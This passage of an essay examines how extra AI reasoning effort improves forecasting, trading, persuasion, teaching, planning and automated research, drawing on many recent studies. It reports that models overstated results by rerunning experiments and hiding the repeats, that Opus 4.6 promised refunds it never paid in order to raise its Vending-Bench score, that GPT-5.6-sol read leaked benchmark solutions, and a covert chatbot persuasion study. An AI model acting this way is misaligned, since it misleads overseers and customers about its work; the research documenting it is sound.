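It is hard to say how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, because nobody can observe q. The published figures imply that always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.20, and Opus 4.6 improved on that by about a third. Its calibration error, the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match how often events happen, was only 0.005. So to improve much further, it would have to better distinguish events that happen from those that don't, through better evidence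 or better judgement.

Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24. In the other cases, the model may have lacked crucial information, or an unlikely outcome may have happened. One of the 24 concerned whether Nigerian university lecturers would strike for at least a week. Opus 4.6 gave a 72% probability, relying on a union leader's threat that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. A better agent, built by Liptay and colleagues, identified signs of compromise and put the probability at 30%, and no qualifying strike took place. Better reasoning could have helped here because the evidence was already available.

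*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested how much fresh evidence helps forecasting by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. GPT 5.5 answered 330 questions without a list of options and could revise its answers as articles arrived. It got 24.8% right with daily news and 17.9% without new articles. In another test, the model answered each question separately, one day before the outcome. It got 31.2% right when it could search repeatedly, twice its score when it received only the results of a single search.

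Averaging forecasts from more bots soon stops helping. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of a tournament on an online forecasting platform, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, with little difference between team sizes. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the smaller teams because each added bot ranked lower on the leaderboard. This limit applies to adding weaker forecasters, so averaging more runs of the best bot might have given a different result.

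### Experiments with reasoning effort

The same tournament included a fairly clean test of longer thinking. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair had the same prompt, but one used standard reasoning effort and the other used higher effort. The higher-effort bot won in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen once in 256 tournaments. The pairs weren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions.

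Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a 10-point lead means that a forecaster gave about 10% more probability to what happened. Higher effort raised GPT-5.1's score from 4.6 to 11.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 6.2 to 8.9 and GPT-5.2's from 6.5 to 8.6. These comparisons cover only two effort settings, too few to show where the gains stop.

Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five effort settings. Accuracy rose with effort up to the high setting, then levelled off between high and xhigh. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort than at lower settings, so some of the gain may have come from finding more evidence.

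This plateau came from how the model used its evidence, not from missing information. At the same xhigh setting and with access to the same news, GPT 5.5 got more questions right when it considered each one afresh. Goel and colleagues think it had failed to revise its earlier forecasts enough.

A better procedure can also replace some of the effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. An agent that only searched and reasoned did much worse at low effort than at medium or high. A method that broke each question into factors and searched for evidence on each was more accurate at all three settings, and its accuracy depended much less on effort. It also needed substantially fewer searches at medium and high effort.

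Early reasoning models showed no such advantage. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), OpenAI's o1 had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.208 for GPT-4o and 0.207 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models. This compares different models, though, and all of them are now old.

### Leaked answers

Researchers often test models on events that have already happened so that they don't have to wait for the results. A model may then find the answer instead of predicting it. If a model that would normally score 0.150 finds the answer to one question in ten, its score improves to 0.135. That 0.015 improvement is as large as a year's progress on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with expert forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

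Leaks are especially misleading in experiments on thinking time, because a model that works longer usually searches more and so has more chances to find an article from after the event. Its score can then rise with thinking time even if its forecasting hasn't improved. A similar leak raised GPT-5.6-sol's scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where it read official solutions more often at higher effort.

Goel and colleagues blocked web access and let the model open only articles dated up to the simulated date. They used stored copies because online search services' date filters had proved unreliable. Training data can also leak answers. Claude Opus 4.7, trained on data up to January 2026, appeared to use information about later events when it answered the October 2025 questions that Liptay and colleagues collected. The safest test is a live tournament, where nobody knows the answers when the forecasts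 are due.

### AI against expert forecasters

In the latest live results, the best bots forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. On the logarithmic scale, this means the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did in the second quarter of 2025, and about 0.3% less in summer 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard.

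ForecastBench supports the same conclusion, but its human comparison is weaker. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

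Parity between people and AI bots could mean that both have reached the limit of the available information, or that the bots are catching up and about to overtake people. The bots' standing changed too little between spring and summer to distinguish these possibilities.

### Why a market is a special case

In a market, other people have already done much of the thinking, and their trades have moved the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 70 cents, and q is 0.7. A model that estimates the probability at 0.9 buys the contract, makes nothing on average and pays a trading fee. If the model instead reasons its way to 0.7, its Brier score is 0.04 better, but it doesn't buy, so it only saves the fee. To make a profit, it needs information that the price doesn't already reflect, or a better interpretation of the public evidence than other traders have.

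In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether extra reasoning produces such profits. They asked small models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google to rank 100 large, heavily traded US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. The models received numerical data, news with company names, or news with the names removed. The trading rule was fixed: buy the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest and hold each position for five days. Only the reasoning setting varied. Each trade cost 0.1% of its value.

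Raising effort from the baseline to low did not reliably improve results in any of the nine combinations of model and information. Six estimates were positive and three were negative, and none differed from zero by more than its margin of error. Chen and Wang made more than 800,000 predictions, but stocks rise and fall together on any one day, so the main evidence is 241 daily differences in return.

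That is very little data for returns this noisy. Chen and Wang considered 0.0025% of capital a day the smallest gain worth having. Even with their most precise comparison, they could reliably detect only gains of about 0.062% a day or more, or roughly 16% a year. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of days, detecting the smallest worthwhile gain would take about 600 years of trading. The experiment therefore can't rule out a worthwhile gain or a harmful effect.

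Some settings also added hardly any thinking. GPT-5.6 Luna used 371,000 reasoning tokens in the whole study. Assuming it used none at its baseline setting, it averaged about 92 per batch of 25 stocks at low effort, or fewer than four per stock. DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 tokens per batch with reasoning turned on, so it was the only serious test of long thinking.

Chen and Wang also ran DeepSeek's model at higher reasoning settings. They compared all four settings, with three runs of each, on portfolios formed on 48 of the days. Maximum effort produced lower returns than no reasoning for all three kinds of information, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On news without company names, low effort returned 0.09% a day less than no reasoning, which was a significant difference. Over the full year, the same comparison showed a small gain from low effort, so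 the 48-day result is weak evidence that reasoning lowers returns.

Prediction markets provide more evidence that prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from such markets and shows forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had beaten it by enough to rule out luck across so many tests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also finds that superforecasters added far more information than the models did in the one round with published human forecasts, which suggests that the price leaves some information out.

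Market prices can't reflect all available information, because then nobody would earn anything from the research that informs them. GPT-5.4 beat the market's forecasts on the 90 Polymarket questions at every effort level, though the sample is small. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes one founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the profits came from skill, they could have come from faster news or better data instead of longer reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that as events approached, market prices reflected breaking news faster than language models' forecasts did. Longer thinking could widen that gap by delaying the forecast.

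### Weather and the moving horizon

Even the laws of physics and very good measurements aren't enough to forecast the weather far ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning small differences in its present state grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that this can happen in a system of only three simple equations, with no randomness.

If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it reaches a size E, too large for a useful forecast, after

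T × log₂(E/e)

days. Suppose T is two days. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and making the measurements ten times as accurate extends it by 6.6. This is another logarithmic return, but on better measurements. Once a computer has solved the equations accurately, solving them more accurately from the same measurements adds almost nothing.

Extra computation is still useful. Weather services, for example, run many simulations from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 70 of 100 simulations, the forecast can be 70%. Running more simulations brings the forecast closer to q but doesn't make q more informative.

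Satellites, better methods for combining observations and more realistic models have extended the useful range of weather forecasts by roughly a day per decade. Lorenz argued that these gains couldn't continue indefinitely, because errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. Estimates of the limit for day-to-day weather are often around two weeks. That limit doesn't apply to averages. A forecaster can say in January that July will be warmer without knowing whether it will rain on July 10.

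Political and economic events have no equations as reliable as those for the atmosphere, so nobody can calculate a similar horizon for them. Forecasts tend to improve as the event approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found this for both language models and markets, and attributed it to the additional information that becomes available. A model asked about an election a year away may therefore gain more from updating its forecast every week than from using the same number of tokens on the first day.

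## Persuasion and advice: results that depend on people

Whether an AI model changes someone's mind depends on what that person already believes, how attentive they are and whether they trust the model. The model usually has little of this information before it writes. Longer thinking may produce a better argument, but it can't reveal how that person will react.

A model may be persuasive because it is large, was trained to persuade, has a longer exchange with the person or does more thinking before each message. Experiments on people have mostly measured the first three factors rather than thinking time.

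### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 models and 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

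| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
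| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Training mattered more than size. The newer GPT-4o gained more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in basic training. The rows on conversation compare a dialogue with a single message. Participants could stop after two turns, so these rows don't show that a long dialogue works better than a short one.

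In the closest test of extra computation per message, the model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. A reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations then picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. This is a form of parallel thinking with a learned checker. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies are more alike.

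A simple calculation shows how far such a search might go. Suppose the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of N replies then gains, on average,

r × s × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, choosing among 20 replies gained 0.8 points. If r and s stayed the same, choosing among 1,000 would gain about 1.4, so fifty times the computation would add 0.6 points. Over-optimising for the reward model's scores could make the real gain smaller. Nobody can read a curve from the experiments themselves, because each used a single number of candidates.

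### Thinking before each message

No published experiment seems to have changed only how long a model thinks before each message and measured the effect on people. *Reasoning or Rambling* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of thinking, but on persuading other AI models. In one test, the persuader tried to talk a model out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. When the persuader thought first and kept its thinking hidden, its success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. The researchers suggest that thinking sometimes brought conflicting points into the message. A model that thinks may also detect that it is defending a wrong answer.

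Success rose by 21 points on average when the listener could also read the persuader's thinking, but much of that gain came from length. In a follow-up test, the persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time without its thinking text and 65.8% with it. The success rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated over and over. Padding would presumably sway people less, so these results are a poor guide to human listeners.

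Experiments that show people a model's thinking test how people respond to it, not whether more thinking improves the advice. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users asked a chatbot for help with personal problems and saw different kinds of thinking text for five seconds, but the chatbot's final suggestions came from the same prompting in every condition.

Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of thinking time either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a pilot in which Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Claude ran with thinking on and DeepSeek with thinking off, but the models also came from different companies and were trained differently. Those differences alone can have a large effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier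 Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of listeners to its side, compared with 11.8% for Grok 4.

### AI against expert persuaders

AI can already beat skilled people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with five groups of human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether their partner was a person. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

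| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their small gain in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

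In the last experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Thinking time seems to explain little of the AI's lead. The models began to answer in under a second, which left almost no time to reason beforehand, and averaged 294 words per reply. Debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The AI only waited during the imposed delay, so this doesn't test the effect of slower and more careful thought.

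The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups and models in the first two experiments, the number of claims closely tracked the persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate. The volume of material is therefore a likely cause, but telling a model to argue with information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that this instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

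### Limits set by the listener

Listeners' prior beliefs limit how far they can be persuaded. Someone who rates their agreement with a statement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, and the AI's lead over people was smaller among listeners who agreed more at the start. But the models don't seem to have been close to a limit on these issues. Of the listeners who began opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

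The change mostly faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

A message also has to reach people. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit the conversation. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

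The eight-week covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert campaign and by 21 points after the open conversation. The margin of error around the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may not have changed support at all.

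Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of those users never encountered it. The average effect of such a campaign is

share of people reached × effect on those people.

The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives an average effect of about 0.035 standard deviations. Even if longer thinking doubled the effect on everyone reached, the average would rise only to 0.07, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

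Even the people who heard the covert chatbot's argument changed their views far less than those in the open conversation, so reach isn't the whole explanation. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but changed their views no more.

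Distrust seems to matter most when a model has to hide what it's doing. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product even when the researchers had warned them and labelled the products, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When the model was told to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%.

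### Trying a message before sending it

Unlike a chess program, a persuader can't take back a failed attempt, because it may change how the listener hears the next one. Simulating the listener helps only if the model has enough information about them.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. The persuader had to steer a listener towards one of three proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Two particular facts would win the listener over, but revealing everything would lead to a different choice. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that weighed facts correctly, ignored rhetoric and answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

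OpenAI's reasoning model o3 persuaded a program 65% of the time when it could see what the program knew and wanted, compared with 22% for people. When the persuader had to find this out by asking, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%. In that version, o3 did too little to get the information it needed. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts.

o3 had more success with human listeners. In a second experiment, people played the listener with assigned preferences, and o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing those preferences, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though this difference could be due to chance. People may volunteer clues or respond to rhetoric, so a persuader can do well without an accurate model of the listener. The experiments didn't vary o3's thinking time.

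A company with many users might not need to simulate anyone, because it could send different messages to different people, measure which work and use the results as the missing checker. The reward model from the 2025 study is a small version of this idea.

The smaller the difference the company wants to detect, the more people it needs to test. Suppose the standard deviation of people's opinion changes is 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two messages, a test needs about 6,300 people per message. Detecting a 0.1-point difference takes a hundred times as many, or about 630,000 per message. Most researchers can't recruit that many people, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could.

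A better checker could make thinking time more valuable. In the formula for choosing among replies, doubling r doubles the gain, while increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises it by only 73%. It therefore makes sense for a company to improve the checker before paying for a much wider search.

This is a strong objection to the claim that persuasion can never be checked, but the checker would still have gaps. Average results don't show what will work on a particular listener. A company can observe purchases and donations directly, but it has to ask people about their opinions, and a test that ends with the conversation can't show whether a change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations and found no significant gain in persuasiveness. Using the reward model to choose replies did make those models more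 persuasive, but it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

### Teaching, writing and noisy graders

Extra thinking also helps unevenly in other kinds of work that depend on human judgement. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,012 questions from examinations for teachers in the United States, China and India, and ran several models with thinking on and off. With thinking, the average score of Qwen3.5's 4-billion-parameter version rose from 76.3% to 83.9%, and that of the 397-billion version from 90.4% to 94.1%. A newer model, Qwen3.6 35B, gained almost nothing.

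The gains also depended on the type of question. Across the Qwen3.5 models, thinking added 4.5 to 10.8 points on general literacy and knowledge, and 4.0 to 7.9 on teaching a particular subject. On general principles of teaching, which include judgements about how to handle learners, scores rose or fell by at most 1.3 points.

Noisy grading could in theory produce such a flat result. Suppose a grader accepts good answers with probability t and bad ones with probability f. If thinking raises the true share of good answers by some amount, then

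measured gain = (t − f) × true gain.

A grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would measure a true gain of 10 points as 6. A gain of 8 points would shrink to 1.3 only if t − f were about 0.16, which means the grader could barely tell good answers from bad.

The teaching examinations had more reliable grading. About 89% of the questions have an answer key. Two AI models graded the rest, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of three education experts on a sample of 500 answers. The flat result therefore probably comes from the questions or the models. Some questions may depend on knowing the accepted teaching doctrine, which a model can't gain by thinking longer. HealthBench's flat curve is harder to interpret because its grader made more serious errors. Neither benchmark measures the outcome of advice, such as whether a pupil learns or a patient recovers.

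Writing is harder to measure because readers can reasonably disagree about which draft is better. Suppose longer thinking improves an essay enough that 55% of readers prefer the new version to the earlier one. A test would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 50 comparisons, the test would usually miss the improvement, and the result would look like a plateau.

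AI graders are cheaper, but they can make a flat curve appear to rise. Zhao and colleagues found that the AI listeners they tested were more convinced by arguments with meaningless padding. If extra thinking makes a draft longer, a grader with the same bias will score it higher even if readers see no improvement. Testers can control for this by comparing drafts of equal length. They can also include pairs in which they already know which draft is better, such as a good essay and a copy with its paragraphs out of order. If the graders can't tell those apart, a flat curve isn't evidence that extra thinking has stopped helping.

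## Long-term planning and research: slow and costly feedback

A charity that tests two fundraising messages can count the donations within days. If it opens a clinic, it may wait years to learn whether it picked the right town, and it will never see what would have happened in another. Choosing the town is open-ended planning, where nobody has defined the goal exactly, the consequences come late, and no simulator gives the outcome. In closed planning, such as drawing up a hospital rota, a program can check at once whether a plan covers every shift and breaks no rules. Many projects involve both, such as when a research team has to schedule its computer time, which is closed, and decide which questions deserve that time, which is open-ended.

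### How errors build up

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and one unrepaired error ruins the plan. If the planner catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the plan succeeds with probability

[1 − e(1 − c)]^n.

If each step of a 100-step plan has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that the finished plan has no errors is about 37% if nobody catches any, and about 90% if the planner catches and fixes nine in ten.

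| Errors | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% per step, none caught | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% per step, none caught | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% per step, nine in ten caught | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% per step, 99 in 100 caught | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

More careful thinking might halve the error rate, but catching nine errors in ten helps a long plan far more. Extra thinking can also help catch errors, as long as there is some sign of them. A wrong line of code may fail a test within seconds, while a wrong guess about salaries may go unnoticed until every candidate turns down the job.

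Delayed feedback adds work even if every error eventually comes to light. Suppose each error shows only after d further steps, which the planner then has to redo. If the error rate is e, each correct step takes (1 + ed)/(1 − e) steps of work on average. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-step plan takes 101 steps if errors show immediately and about 152 if they show 50 steps later. The 51 extra steps may take only a few minutes in a program, but they take a year if each step takes a week.

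This model is pessimistic, since real plans survive many mistakes. Still, it explains why AI systems can sometimes complete long tasks but are reliable only on short ones. With a constant error rate, a system that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 2.6 hours and 99% of tasks that take seven minutes.

Actual work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks. The companies may also measure length and success differently, so the ratios are rough.

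### Choosing which experiments to run

A laboratory that can run one experiment a week gets 52 results a year. A model that thinks a hundred times as long between experiments still gets 52, so the extra thinking can only improve which experiments it runs and what it concludes from them. Suppose 5% of the experiments would normally lead to something useful, or 2.6 a year. Doubling that share would give 5.2. A perfect choice every week would give 52, a twentyfold improvement, and thinking longer about the choice could not raise the number further.

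*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of gain on eight AI research tasks. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one, which is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. Each run gets 40 hours of GPU time, and the model can write unlimited tokens within 120 hours.

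The main measure is the GPU time that the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model rated 2 reaches the score in half the expert's GPU time. Claude Opus 5.0's rating rose from low to medium to max effort. It rose again when the model had to keep thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model was then 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary max effort, but the margin of error runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

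The number of experiments hardly changed, at about 23 per run with the extra thinking and 22 without, although the two averages may cover different tasks. With the extra thinking, the model searched the literature more widely, often predicted results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 without.

The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%, which is poor value at this scale. Forty hours of GPU time cost only $100 at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, so a 1.38-fold gain in efficiency would save about $28. If the same gain carried over to a company spending $10 million on experiments, it would save about $2.8 million. Thinking time that improves the choice of experiments by the same amount is therefore worth more when the experiments are more expensive.

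In all these runs, the model received a reliable score after each experiment. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried withholding the scores and the exact scoring method. Opus 5.0's rating fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own test sets to replace the missing feedback, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly.

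### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score at all. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for GPUs. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

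The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the experiments were badly motivated and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests, but a negative result from a small test is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a small experiment gives a positive result 30% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. A negative result lowers the idea's chance of being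 right only to 16%.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to change the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

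Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Opus 4.8 had a rating of 0.84 on TasteVal, not clearly different from the best human experts. So a model can be about as good as experts at improving a known score and still fail when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

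Even a clear score can mislead if it is noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

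Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, which can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. The best human researchers in TasteVal instead measured the variation between identical runs first, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

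GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training. They did better on Epoch AI's test but still didn't match the human method, which suggests that carrying out the answer was difficult even for models that knew it.

Models have also shown weak judgement in more recent tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. These tests compare models with a standard, so they don't show how much models would gain from thinking longer.

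### People and AI with more time

An early comparison suggested that people make better use of long time budgets than AI agents do. In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same set of research engineering problems, RE-Bench. Every agent beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook the best agents when both had eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most were no better than the starting solution.

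The experts' scores kept rising with larger time budgets. But METR calculated the scores for larger budgets by taking the best result from several experts, so they show the benefit of adding people, not whether one person gains by working longer.

The experts' advantage on long runs has since disappeared, at least on tasks with a clear score. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 2.30, so it needed less than half the GPU time of the best expert on each task. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time. Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

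That progress came from combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the lack of new components can't explain why some research still needs people. Forty hours on one GPU may just be too little time to invent a method, or these tasks may not require one.

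Better models also save time for the people who use them. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Running a simulated business

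Simulated businesses test whether a model can pursue a goal for months without losing track. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, a model ordered stock for a vending machine, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Some models made good profits on average, but all had runs that collapsed. A model might assume a delivery had arrived, fail to restock the machine and then build one wrong explanation on another. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the daily fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI. The collapses didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its history, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

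The second version simulates a year, gives the model $500 to start with, and adds suppliers who overcharge or deliver late. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap is probably smaller now. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, which raised its score because only the money in the bank counts.

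These results compare models without varying thinking time. The simulation is also easier to learn from than a real business, because a developer can run the same year thousands of times and train a model on the outcomes. A shopkeeper gets each year only once and can't tell whether the plan or the weather caused a bad one.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

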